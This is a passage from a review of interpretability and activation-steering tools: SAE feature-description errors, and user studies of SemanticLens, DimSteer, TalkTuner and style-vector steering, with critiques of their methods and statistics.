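ConceptViz and Concept Explorer embed each feature's description and use that embedding to place the feature on a map. Two features with the same description therefore land in nearly the same place even if their directions inside the model are unrelated, and a feature with a wrong description lands in the wrong part of the map. SAE Semantic Explorer also uses descriptions to select features, but it maps the features' own directions.

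A labelling error seems to have spread to the map in Concept Explorer. To produce the descriptions, Marcílio-Jr and Eler gave GPT5-mini the passages that activated each feature, with the activating word in double angle brackets. Several descriptions mention these brackets as if they were part of the text, such as one about interface words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The paper also lists placeholder markers of this kind among the concepts found on the map. The brackets probably came from the labelling prompt, in which case this group reflects how the researchers formatted their examples rather than anything in SmolLM2.

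More ordinary errors come from the choice of examples. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest activations, like those in ConceptViz, fit those activations well but often fail for weaker ones. Sampling examples from the whole range can instead produce descriptions too broad to be useful. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give the example of a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". This feature would turn up in a search for clothing but not in one for experience or achievement.

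A feature can also fail to respond to text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 Gemma features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages. People compared the passages that got no response with the originals and rated 79% of these new passages indistinguishable, so poorly matched passages rarely explain the failures. These features came from an SAE with about a million features, and SAEs with more features do worse on this test, so the problem is probably milder in ConceptViz.

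For steering, the most relevant question is whether a description predicts what a feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this with Neuronpedia descriptions of Gemma-2-2b features, the same kind that ConceptViz uses. They amplified a feature and two random ones, and asked a language model which of the three sets of outputs matched the description. It chose correctly 49.2% of the time, where chance is 33.3%. If it recognised the right set for a share s of the features and guessed for the rest, then

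s + (1 − s)/3 = 0.492

which gives s ≈ 0.24. On this rough reading, the description was a useful guide to steering for only about a quarter of the features. Some of the failures may be due to the judge or to features with little effect on the output, so the descriptions are not necessarily to blame for all of them.

Descriptions based on the words a feature promotes did better, at 56.5%, and combining both kinds of evidence did better still. One feature in the paper shows why, since it activates on text about business and competition but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". ConceptViz's detail panel shows the promoted words, so a user who opens the feature can see this. But the search compares the query only with a feature's description, so a search for "war" might never find this feature. The matrix has the same limitation, because it can correct a feature's description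 only after someone has found the feature.

ConceptViz has one way of finding features without using their descriptions. A user can select a word in their own text and list the other features that are highly active on it. In a second example, an expert looking for superheroes selected names such as Superman and Batman. The list included a feature that also activates on Harry Potter but not on Hercules, so it seems to represent characters from entertainment franchises. The expert discarded another feature on the list because it activated on unrelated passages.

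## Testing an explanation by switching features off: the SemanticLens study

Labarta and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers two known faults in CLIP and asked them to correct the predictions with SemanticLens, the web tool with the scaling slider described earlier. Labarta's team knows of only two previous studies that measured how people respond to steering. One is the ConceptViz study, in which the students had no fault to correct. In the other, researchers asked 190 people whether they could perceive emotions steered into a language model's text. Neither study examined whether steering helps someone work out why a model is wrong.

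### From a wrong answer to a test

The workflow has four steps: predict, review, hypothesize and test. Labarta and colleagues illustrate it with the melanoma photograph that has the word "regular" written over it. When the user selects the photograph, SemanticLens runs WhyLesionCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and displays the model's wrong answer and its confidence. The user then reviews a table of features sorted by their attribution to that answer. Each row gives a feature's attribution, activation and description, and the user can open the images that activate the feature most strongly. Feature 30496 is at the top, and its images suggest that it responds to text.

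The user now hypothesizes that the model is reading the word. If so, removing the feature should change the answer. To test this, the user moves the slider to −1, reruns the model and gets the correct answer.

If the answer had stayed wrong, the user would have learned less, because the lettering might not matter or other features might carry the same information. The second explanation is plausible because CLIP has separate features for single letters. Users can therefore adjust several features and rerun the model with all the changes at once.

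In a second example, CLIP gave a photograph of a female doctor scores of 53% for "nurse", 42% for "doctor" and 2% for "lab coat". Suppressing a feature labelled "woman" changed these to 5%, 85% and 3%. The ratio of "nurse" to "doctor" fell from 1.26 to 0.06. Many small changes might have flipped such a close result, so the size of the shift is better evidence of the feature's effect than the change in the top answer.

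### Two faults and eight participants

The participants worked on subjects ranging from vision-language models to weather and emotion recognition. Some knew explanation methods well and others not at all. Only P1 had used steering before. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, and participants thought aloud as they worked.

The study used two tasks with two photographs each. In the text task, words in the picture misled a small CLIP model. In the job task, a larger CLIP model gave women lower-status jobs than men. The percentages in the table are attributions to CLIP's wrong answer.

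| True label | CLIP's answer | A feature behind the error | A feature that fits the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Zebra | letter "z" (8.1%) | banana (−6.8%) |
| Berlin | Alexandra | letter "a" (12.8%) | city (−3.7%) |
| Doctor | Nurse | woman (7.1%) | medical (20.6%) |
| CEO | Secretary | woman (11.6%) | suit (13.2%) |

In each task, participants began with the attributions alone. The researchers enabled the sliders only after participants had noticed the wrong predictions and begun to explain them, or had stopped making progress. This allows a comparison of each person's work before and after the sliders were enabled, but by then everyone had also had some practice with the tool. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the sliders from the effect of practice.

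Most of the findings below are counts of participants who said or did something. The researchers got these counts by tagging the transcripts with codes such as "causal test completed". A language model proposed the initial codes, and the researchers checked and revised them. They mention 22 codes but list counts for 15. A count such as six out of eight depends partly on how someone read the transcripts, and the researchers don't report how well different coders agreed.

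### Everyone corrected both faults

| Participant | Text task: recognised the fault | Text task: identified the feature | Text task: attempts | Job task: identified the feature | Job task: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| P2 | Yes | No | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| P3 | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| P4 | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| P5 | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| P6 | Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes | 1 |
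| P7 | No | No | 4 | Yes | 2 |
| P8 | Yes | Yes | 1 | No | 2 |

All eight participants recognised the fault in the job task, and all eight corrected both faults. They needed an average of 2.1 attempts in the text task and 1.5 in the job task. One version of the paper prints 1.3 for the job task, but the eight values add up to 12. Five participants needed fewer attempts in the job task, one needed the same number and two needed more. Labarta and colleagues suspect a learning effect, because the job task always came last, and most participants found it easier. The job task also used a different CLIP model, so the averages don't show which fault is harder to correct.

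They also point out a ceiling effect. When everybody succeeds, the success rate can't distinguish an excellent tool from an adequate one, and with eight people even a perfect record leaves the true rate quite uncertain. The faults were also easy to spot. The tool showed the true label next to each photograph, so anyone who saw a banana with lettering on it and the answer "zebra" could guess the cause without looking at any features. P5 remarked before the sliders appeared that one could already guess the model had recognised the text. P3 wanted a task where people "genuinely could not figure it out on their own".

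A method from Dreyer and colleagues could supply harder cases. They record each feature's average contribution to a class, then flag a photograph if the feature's attribution is more than three standard deviations above that average. After checking the flagged features by hand, they collected over 220 failures, including confusion between the two meanings of "crane". The method should work well for a banana labelled "zebra", since photographs of real zebras seldom contain the letter "z". But it could easily miss the job fault. If most of the nurses in the reference photographs are women, a high attribution for "woman" is normal for that class, so the method would not flag it.

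### What participants trusted

Before the sliders appeared, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because the explanations seemed plausible. One of them, P4, said the explanation was consistent with both the photograph and the prediction. Afterwards, six of the eight participants based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. P4 now liked being able to change a feature's influence and check whether the prediction changed with it.

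This is a better basis for trust, but participants disagreed about what it shows. P8 called the corrected prediction "a proof for the hypothesis", while P5 called the link between slider and output a correlation. For this photograph, P5 was too cautious, because only the slider setting changed between the two runs and so it caused the difference in output. P8 was too confident, since correcting one photograph doesn't confirm that the feature's description is accurate or that the fix works in general.

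Five participants mentioned limits of their causal claims unprompted. Three wanted more evidence before they would fully trust the method. P2 asked for results on a complete test set, and P5 considered the method too uncertain for medical use without robustness tests.

Seven participants valued the example images, but four found the text descriptions confusing. This fits the earlier finding that an automatic label can be a poor guess, and it suggests that practitioners would rather judge a feature from its images.

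### P7's correction without a diagnosis

P7 corrected the text fault in four attempts without recognising the fault or identifying the responsible feature. Labarta and colleagues take this as a sign that steering can help people discover things without starting from a hypothesis. P2 also worked without a stated hypothesis, while the other six said what they expected before making a change.

Whether P7 discovered anything depends on what P7 knew afterwards. Switching features off by trial and error can at least show which one causes a mistake. P7 made a discovery if the successful change led P7 to look at the feature's images and realise that the model was reading the word, but just seeing the right answer appear would have taught P7 nothing that applied to the next photograph. The paper records that P7 had not identified the problem, but doesn't describe what P7 concluded from the correction.

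SemanticLens makes it fairly easy for a user to change the model's answer without understanding the features involved. It ranks the features most likely to matter first, so the user can start at the top and switch off one after another until the answer changes, without reading any descriptions.

A rough calculation shows how much this ranking might help. Suppose 64 features are active, as in Dreyer and colleagues' SAEs, and switching off any one of k of them would correct the answer. Someone who tried features one at a time in random order would need, on average,

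65 / (k + 1)

attempts. That is 32.5 if only one feature works. An average of 2.1 attempts would require about 30 of the 64 features to work, which seems unlikely. So the participants probably weren't choosing at random, but the calculation can't tell us whether they understood the features or just worked down the list. A short script that works down the list would show how many attempts the ranking needs with no person involved. Labarta and colleagues don't report one. They also don't explain how they counted attempts across the two photographs in a task, or whether moving several sliders before a rerun counts as one attempt.

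Three of the 16 corrections, including P7's, came from participants who had not identified the responsible feature. P2 corrected the text fault by amplifying the features for "banana" and "city", which outweighed the lettering without removing its influence. This method works only if the right features are active and strong enough. A practitioner who uses it could also finish the session without knowing that the model reads text.

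A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of understanding. Researchers would learn more by asking each participant to name the cause and then predict what the model will do with a new photograph.

### Why most participants switched features off

Before they had the sliders, seven participants looked through the descriptions and images for suspicious features, and four of these also started with the features that had the highest attribution. Once they had the sliders, seven participants relied on suppressing features, and only P2 and P5 amplified any. P5 first suppressed text features, which reduced "zebra" from 72% to 11%, and then amplified banana features until "banana" reached 80%.

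Labarta and colleagues suspect that the interface encourages suppression because it sorts features by their attribution to the wrong answer. The table of photographs supports this. The letter "z" feature has an attribution of 8.1% to "zebra", so it appears near the top of the list. The banana feature counts against "zebra", at −6.8%, so it belongs at the opposite end, where few people will look.

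The ranking can also mislead people who only want to suppress. For the doctor whom CLIP called a nurse, the "medical" feature has nearly three times the attribution of "woman". But a medical setting presumably also supports "doctor", so removing that feature may lower both scores and leave the order unchanged. In debugging, the practitioner knows the right label and could sort by the difference between the two attributions. These numbers are made up, apart from the rounded attributions to "nurse":

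| Feature | Attribution to "nurse" | Attribution to "doctor" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 21 | 24 | −3 |
| Woman | 7 | −3 | 10 |

Sorting by difference moves "woman" to the top as a candidate for suppression and "medical" to the bottom, where the tool could suggest amplifying it.

Labarta and colleagues call suppression a test of necessity and amplification a test of sufficiency. "Necessity" fits well enough. If suppressing the feature removes the error, then the error on this photograph depended on that feature, given everything else the model had computed. "Sufficiency" fits less well, because P2 and P5 amplified features for the right answer. Testing whether a text feature is sufficient to cause the error would require switching it on in a photograph of a banana without lettering and checking whether the answer becomes wrong. The SemanticLens slider can't do this, because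 it has no effect on inactive features.

Hufe and colleagues both strengthened and weakened the influence of lettering. Each of the attention heads they study divides its attention between the image patches and CLIP's summary token. The researchers set the summary token's share to a value α between 0 and 1 and divided the remaining 1 − α among the patches in their original proportions. When they increased α, the heads passed on less of the lettering and misleading words had less effect, while decreasing α gave the words more effect. Shifting the effect in both directions across a dataset is much stronger evidence than correcting one photograph.

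### What participants thought the slider did

Only P8 understood that the slider multiplies a feature's activation, with −1 removing it and 1 doubling it. P3, P4, P6 and P7 thought of it as adjusting the model's weights, P2 as fine-tuning, and P5 as some kind of contrastive change. Labarta and colleagues don't describe P1's view. All the participants work in machine learning, so the tool's explanation must have been inadequate for its intended users.

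Participants could evidently correct the photographs without understanding how the slider worked. But a practitioner who thinks the slider has changed the weights could close the tool believing that the fault is gone. The study doesn't show whether anyone believed this, and two of the participants who misunderstood the slider, P2 and P5, warned that a correction might not generalise.

Someone who thinks in terms of weights might also expect a setting of 1 to strengthen any feature. They might conclude that a feature is irrelevant when the slider has no effect, though the feature may just be inactive. Labarta and colleagues suggest tooltips or animations. It might be simpler to show the activation before and after the change, such as "3.3 → 0", and disable the slider when the activation is zero.

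Two participants noticed that changes build up. After P5 combined suppression and amplification, for example, the final answer didn't show which changes had been needed. To find out, a user would have to undo them one at a time and rerun the model. This is a minor nuisance with two sliders, but with ten, someone could easily blame the wrong feature.

### Correcting one photograph and correcting the model

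Seven participants named at least one risk when the interviewers asked about concerns. P2, P6 and P8 worried that changing one feature might have unintended effects on others. P1 and P3 thought that too much steering could make the whole model worse. P1, P2 and P5 stressed that a change that corrects one prediction isn't guaranteed to help with others. P1, the only participant with experience of steering, wanted a change to work across different datasets.

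Hufe and colleagues tested the same medical model on whole datasets of skin lesions and found that overlaid words reduced its accuracy by up to 22%. Permanently switching off attention heads raised accuracy on images with words by up to 19.3%, and also raised it on images without them in three of the four datasets. Suppressing feature 30496 might have a similar effect, but a test on one melanoma photograph can't establish that.

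Practitioners can also reduce errors caused by text in images without changing the model's internals. Dreyer and colleagues found that putting a class name into a phrase such as "an image of" made CLIP more robust to this text. A practitioner could use the same phrasing for every photograph, so it would be a sensible alternative to compare with suppression.

P8 suggested that SemanticLens display a global score to show users whether a local correction is worth its effects elsewhere. The tool doesn't have one yet. The software would calculate the score by applying the same change to a reference set of photographs and counting the predictions that become right or wrong.

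Suppose a practitioner wants to suppress the "woman" feature on every photograph. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Photographs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 female doctors | 55 | 85 |
| 100 female nurses | 90 | 70 |
| 200 male doctors and nurses | 180 | 180 |
| 100 photographs labelled "bride" | 95 | 60 |
| All 500 | 420 | 395 |

The change improves accuracy for doctors but reduces it for nurses, because it moves photographs of women from "nurse" to "doctor" whichever label is right. Classifications of men stay the same because the feature is inactive in their photographs. Overall accuracy falls by 5 percentage points.

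However, a practitioner whose application only sorts doctors from nurses could leave out the brides. The total would then rise from 325 to 335 out of 400, and the same change would look worthwhile. The usefulness of a single score therefore depends on which photographs it counts, so the user should be able to see the separate rows.

Hufe and colleagues' results show the same problem with real data. One of their CLIP models lost 0.24 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, well within their one-point limit. It lost 1.17 points on a food dataset and 1.74 points on an aircraft dataset, neither of which they had used to set the limit. These losses are still small, but an ImageNet score alone would have understated them.

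A global score for CLIP should be quick to compute, because little computation follows the layer to which Dreyer and colleagues apply their SAEs. The tool could store that layer's output for several thousand photographs and repeat only the remaining steps whenever a user moves a slider. If SemanticLens uses the same layer, the score could probably update almost immediately.

### Features at right angles can still interact

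P6 asked whether the features are orthogonal, with directions at right angles, or whether they influence one another. Orthogonal features can still interact in CLIP, because the model divides by the length of the representation. For example, a photograph might have an activation of 4 for lettering and 3 for banana, with these two directions exactly matching the captions "zebra" and "banana". The length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so "zebra" scores 4/5 = 0.8 and "banana" scores 3/5 = 0.6. Without the lettering, the length is 3 and "banana" scores 3/3 = 1, even though the banana feature is unchanged. (This example leaves out CLIP's earlier rescaling step.) The same division affects every other caption that matches something in the photograph.

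Evidence from language models suggests that side effects are common and that comparing directions predicts them poorly. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards behaviours such as thoroughness or concision by adding a direction to the activations, instead of scaling an SAE feature. Another model scored the outputs from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. For each behaviour that they could steer reliably, they tried five strengths on 96 prompts and measured how all the other scores changed.

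Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Steering was much more selective for some behaviours than for others. In the smallest model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for the detection of harmful intent changed 9.

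The side effects could also depend on which of two traits was steered. Steering that model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. No measure of similarity between two directions can predict this difference, because A is exactly as similar to B as B is to A. The best measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Assuring P6 that two features were orthogonal would therefore not have answered the concern.

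Measuring all these effects took about 128,000 generated texts per model, so a language-model tool could hardly recalculate such a score each time someone moves a slider. Ong and colleagues instead use only text from the unsteered model to estimate how a change will spread through the later layers and which behaviours it will increase or decrease. Their method got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the major side effects it flagged. That might be accurate enough for a warning next to the slider, and the practitioner could then test the behaviours most likely to change.

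## Steering sliders compared with prompts: DimSteer and TalkTuner

People who dislike a language model's answer can type what they want changed, so a steering tool has to compete with prompting, which requires no access to activations. The students who tried ConceptViz did not compare the two, but in *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) asked 16 people to revise the same drafts both by typing instructions and by moving steering sliders. Because the participants were writers working on a text rather than people responsible for a model, the study can show whether sliders are easier to use than typed instructions, but not whether they help anyone repair a model.

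### How DimSteer finds its sliders

ConceptViz users have to name a concept before they can steer it. DimSteer instead proposes controls based on how the model's answers to one prompt differ. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 drafts with some randomness in the choice of words. DimSteer averages each draft's layer 21 activations over all its tokens, which gives one list of numbers per draft, and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the 30 lists. PCA finds the direction in which the lists vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. It also gives the share of the total variation that each direction accounts for.

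DimSteer keeps the top three directions, or axes. PCA doesn't name them or determine which end counts as "more", so a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compares three drafts from each end, labels the axis in one or two words, and indicates which end has more of that property. If two labels share four letters in a row, DimSteer drops the axis with less spread, so users see one to three sliders. This is a crude test for duplicates because, taken literally, it would match "directness" with "boldness", which both contain "ness".

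The study used four shared writing tasks:

| Writing task | Sliders |
|---|---|
| Describe a packed night market | Vivid, Sensational, Atmosphere |
| Describe a sudden thunderstorm | Vividness, Sensory, Dissonance |
| Announce a successful project launch | Formality, Enthusiasm, Tone |
| Ask teammates for urgent help with a crash | Urgency, Formality, Directness |

Some of these labels make poor slider names. "More formality" is clear enough, but "more tone" is not. Each slider also shows sample text from both ends, which should help.

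PCA can only find properties that vary across the drafts. If all 30 drafts are equally polite, there will be no politeness slider, even if the user wants a ruder version. Users can therefore type in a property of their own. DimSteer then has Qwen write contrasting examples and derives a direction from them, using essentially the same method as persona vectors. This took 19 seconds on average.

Moving a slider changes the activations at layer 21 for each new token:

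h′ = h + ‖h‖ Σₖ αₖv̂ₖ

Here h is the list of activations and ‖h‖ is its length. The direction for slider k is v̂ₖ, scaled to length 1, and αₖ is the slider's position, between −1.5 and 1.5. ConceptViz also steers by adding a vector, but the vector added here grows in proportion to ‖h‖. At 1.5, a single slider adds a vector 1.5 times as long as h. Since the PCA directions are at right angles, three sliders at 1.5 add a vector 1.5 × √3, or about 2.6, times as long as h. Mallavarapu and Gu chose the limit of 1.5 after reading outputs at settings up to 3. They chose layer 21 because it is in the middle of a range of layers that worked about equally well in a small pilot.

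Some evidence suggests that the axes match what people want. In an earlier test of the method, eight people wrote 245 requests for style controls across 20 prompts. About 73% of the axes ranked in the top two for a prompt matched a request. Together, these axes covered 44% of the requests, and the most that two axes per prompt could have covered was about 52%. PCA on the text alone did much worse, with 38% of its axes matching a request and 21% of requests covered, so the activations seem to make the useful differences easier to find.

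### Sixteen people and two interfaces

The participants were eight women and eight men. All had experience writing prompts, and 13 used AI for writing every day. Each revised five drafts with both interfaces, four for the shared tasks and one for a prompt of their own. Half started with typed prompts and half with sliders. Both interfaces used the same model and could highlight what had changed between versions. In the slider condition, the researchers told participants to rely on the sliders, although the full tool also accepts typed instructions.

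The ratings below are medians on a scale from 1 to 7. Combined workload is the average of five ratings, the first three in the table plus physical demand and time pressure. The p-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare each person's two ratings.

| Measure | Typed prompts | Sliders | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 | < 0.001 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 | < 0.001 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 | < 0.001 |
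| Combined workload | 4.8 | 1.9 | < 0.001 |
| Perceived success | 6 | 6 | 0.513 |
| "I could get the text to match what I had in mind" | 5 | 6 | 0.480 |
| Average time per task | 5.72 min | 3.22 min | not tested |
| Median revisions per task | 3.5 | 4.5 | not tested |

All 16 participants reported a lower combined workload with the sliders. They rated their own success about the same with both interfaces, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Nobody compared the finished texts without knowing which interface produced them, so participants may have found the sliders easier and settled for slightly worse writing.

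The sliders saved time even though each new setting took an average of 14.9 seconds to produce a draft. At 4.5 changes per task, participants spent about 67 of the 193 seconds waiting. The paper doesn't give the delay for a typed revision, but first drafts took about 12 seconds on average. If typed revisions took the same time as first drafts, participants spent roughly 86 seconds reading, thinking and typing for each instruction, compared with 28 seconds for each slider change. This estimate is approximate because it mixes medians and means.

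The results are surprisingly uniform. Participants took only 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with prompts and 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders, although they could keep revising until they were satisfied. Every participant rated mental demand from 4 to 6 for prompts and from 1 to 3 for sliders. People usually differ more than this on open-ended tasks, and the paper doesn't explain why they didn't here. Participants could probably also guess which interface the researchers had invented. It would be good for another team to repeat the study before anyone relies on the size of these effects.

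The preferences were much less one-sided than the workload ratings. Fourteen of the 16 participants said the sliders took less effort (p = 0.004), but only nine felt more in control with them, and eight would rather type when doing their own writing. Overall, 11 preferred the sliders, but that majority could well be due to chance (p = 0.21). People who preferred typing liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted. Several participants asked for both sliders and typing, which the full tool offers, so the study may understate the tool's appeal.

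### The slider may matter more than the steering

DimSteer replaces the text box with sliders, suggests what to change, and makes the change through activations. Any of these three changes could have reduced participants' effort. A slider marked "formality" could add "make this much more formal" to the prompt instead of changing activations, and participants might have found it just as easy to use. Mallavarapu and Gu cite earlier work in which adjustable controls helped people set preferences they had already put into words. They acknowledge that their study can't separate the benefit of discovering the axes from the benefit of having sliders.

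For anyone deciding whether to build a steering tool, the most useful study would compare two versions of the same labeled sliders, one that changes the prompt and one that changes the activations. If people did equally well with both, the prompt version would be the better practical choice because it also works with models whose activations are inaccessible. The study would still need automated tests to compare how reliably each method controls the model.

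### Would people have asked for the same changes?

Mallavarapu and Gu argue that the sliders help writers recognise changes they would not have thought to request. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered things they wanted to adjust. Fifteen disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt, and one was neutral.

The participants' comments support this only in part. One wanted the thunderstorm to feel more uncomfortable, couldn't find a word for it, and liked the "dissonance" slider. For two others, the slider offered a better word for a change they already had in mind. One had asked for "more seriousness" and recognised it as "formality", and the other wanted a message "more straight to the point" and chose "directness". Both could have typed a request with much the same effect.

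The researchers could have tested the claim more directly. Participants wrote down what they intended to change before seeing the sliders, and half had already revised the same drafts by typing prompts. Counting how many slider labels matched these notes and prompts would show how often people had asked for the same thing, but the paper gives only examples.

The effect appeared weaker in a second, smaller test. Eight other people saw two unmarked sets of three labels for each shared task, one from DimSteer and one from the commercial chat model GPT-5.6 Luna. They saw only the labels and did not use the sliders.

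| Judgement | DimSteer | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred as a set | 21 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Useful | 78 of 96 | 81 of 96 |
| Would have thought to ask for it | 50 of 96 | 65 of 96 |
| Useful, but would not have thought of it | 28 of 96 | 16 of 96 |

These people believed they would have asked for about half of DimSteer's labels, which seems to conflict with the near-unanimous answer in the main study. The questions differed, and people may judge a bare label differently from a slider they have used. DimSteer still did better at suggesting useful things that people hadn't thought of. But a chat model produced an equally useful list from a single request, without sampling or PCA. Eight people are also too few to say how large DimSteer's advantage is.

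### Sliders that change more than their labels

Participants mostly thought that the labels described the changes accurately and that the text changed as they expected (median 5 out of 7 for both). They were less sure that the sliders changed only what the labels described (median 4.5, range 3 to 7), and those ratings were not reliably above the neutral 4 (p = 0.074). This fits the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured.

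Thirteen participants checked their slider changes by highlighting the differences between versions, and nine kept the highlighting on throughout. Five created their own slider, presumably because the existing ones did not cover what they wanted.

It is not known how many sliders had the wrong label. The participants' ratings are weak evidence, because someone who has just moved a slider marked "formality" will look for formality in the new draft. Mallavarapu and Gu did not have independent raters check the labels in this study, and list that as future work. In their earlier test, raters judged that the texts at the two ends of an axis matched the label in 75.6% of ratings, and the rest were neutral or worse. A stricter test would show people the two texts without the label and ask them what had changed.

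### TalkTuner: controlling what a chatbot infers about its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier system, TalkTuner, which puts a panel beside a chat with LLaMa2Chat-13B. The panel shows what the model has apparently inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for each. Users can correct an entry and have the chatbot answer again. Labarta and colleagues did not count TalkTuner among the previous studies of steering.

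The percentages come from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. TalkTuner has one for each category, such as "older adult":

p = σ(x · θ)

Here x is a list of 5,120 activations, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ turns the weighted sum of the activations into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. To obtain x, the software adds a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and takes the activations at its last token. The weights were learned from 13,900 invented conversations in which language models played users of a known type.

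Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes for control, using activations from the end of the user's message. Each probe's weights define a direction, which the software adds to the activations at ten layers. To test this steering, they generated answers to 30 questions per attribute under opposite settings and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its setting, a task on which guessing would score about 50%.

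| Result | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, display probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Reading accuracy, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, display probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

In TalkTuner, the probes that were slightly worse at reading an attribute were better at changing it, so the most accurate detector of a property is not necessarily the best way to control it. The percentage on the panel and the button next to it therefore use different directions. When a user sets the gender to male, the panel shows 100%, but the tool pushes the model's internal state with a fixed strength.

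Nineteen people tried the system, most of them students or researchers. Each used a plain chatbot, then one with the panel, then one with the panel and controls, to plan an outfit, a trip or an exercise routine. After six turns, the panel was right about their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below its accuracy on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Some of its mistakes were still informative. One man found that the panel had classified him as a woman, which explained why the chatbot kept suggesting dresses.

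Participants wanted to see this information (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.00). Nearly half discovered biased answers, often by changing a setting and comparing the results. One had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, but the chatbot planned only 8 days after the socioeconomic setting was changed to "low". Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Two answers can also differ by chance if the chatbot picks words at random, so regenerating an answer with the same settings would have been a useful check. Finding these biases often reduced people's trust in the chatbot, while seeing a correct profile tended to increase it. Five people were uncomfortable with the chatbot inferring their demographics.

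Without being asked, five participants in the TalkTuner study compared the controls with prompting and said they preferred the simpler buttons. One was glad not to have to keep typing the same personal details. But the study had no condition in which people typed those details, so it doesn't show that the buttons worked better. The DimSteer study is clearly better in this respect.

### What people notice in steered text

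The study with 190 participants that Labarta and colleagues did count is *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, by Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026). Its participants read texts from a version of Llama 3 that the researchers had steered towards one of six emotions, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. They did not steer the model themselves. The steering directions were again differences between average activations, this time on Reddit comments labelled by emotion. Ten people rated the texts for each of 19 prompts on scales from 0 to 7.

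| Target emotion | Perceived intensity, unsteered | At the highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Steering clearly worked for five emotions and failed for surprise, but beyond a strength of about 0.15 the texts became harder to understand. Joy peaked at 4.63 just below the highest strength, so more strength did not always produce more of the target emotion. These strengths can't be compared with DimSteer's slider positions, because Diallo and colleagues steered every layer and scaled the steering differently.

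The readers also noticed side effects that an automatic classifier mostly missed. When the model was steered towards anger, they also saw more disgust and sadness in the texts, and when it was steered towards fear, they saw more sadness. The classifier's scores for untargeted emotions mostly stayed flat or fell, so a developer who relied on it alone would have thought the steering more precise than it was.

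Individual readers were not very reliable either. For the five emotions that responded to steering, one person's ratings had a reliability of between 0.24 and 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging over ten people raised this to between 0.71 and 0.87. One person's judgment of a slider's effect is therefore a rather noisy measure, at least for something as subjective as emotion. The study did not include texts from a prompt such as "write this angrily", so we can't conclude from it whether steering conveys emotion better than prompting.

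### From writers to people who maintain a model

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* (2025) describes an interface designed for people with no technical background. It lets them steer features of Llama 3.1 8B and compare responses side by side to see what a change does. User testing suggested that the most valuable use for these users was creating a persona for the model. The designers also concluded that existing tools overwhelm people with choices. The abstract doesn't report the number of participants or any measured comparison with prompting, so the project offers useful design experience more than evidence that steering works better than prompting.

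None of these studies involved practitioners fixing a model. A writer is the best judge of whether a text reads well and can stop as soon as one does, but a practitioner has to know how the same change will affect thousands of texts that nobody will read. DimSteer is currently a poor fit for that job because it derives its sliders from a single prompt. The "formality" direction for the launch announcement may differ from the one for the crash message, so a setting that suits one may affect the other differently.

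Some of the findings probably apply to practitioners. Recognising a problem in a list of suggestions is likely to be easier than thinking of a search term, which is a reason to show ConceptViz users some features they did not search for. Practitioners would also need to compare outputs before and after a change, as most DimSteer users did. A 15-second delay might bother them less than it would a writer, since testing a change on a whole dataset takes far longer. But practitioners may not get the same reduction in workload, because it came mostly from users not having to describe what they wanted. Practitioners can usually describe a known fault, and the hard part is finding its cause.

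## Whether the selected features control the output: CorrSteer and steering benchmarks

TalkTuner needed one set of directions to read the model's estimate of a user's age or gender and another to change it, because the directions that worked best for detection did not work best for control. Likewise, a feature that a display links to an error may not control that error. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) provides evidence on how often a feature that correlates with a behaviour also changes it. The method picks SAE features by correlation, and one version then tests each one by intervention.

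### Picking features by correlation, then testing them

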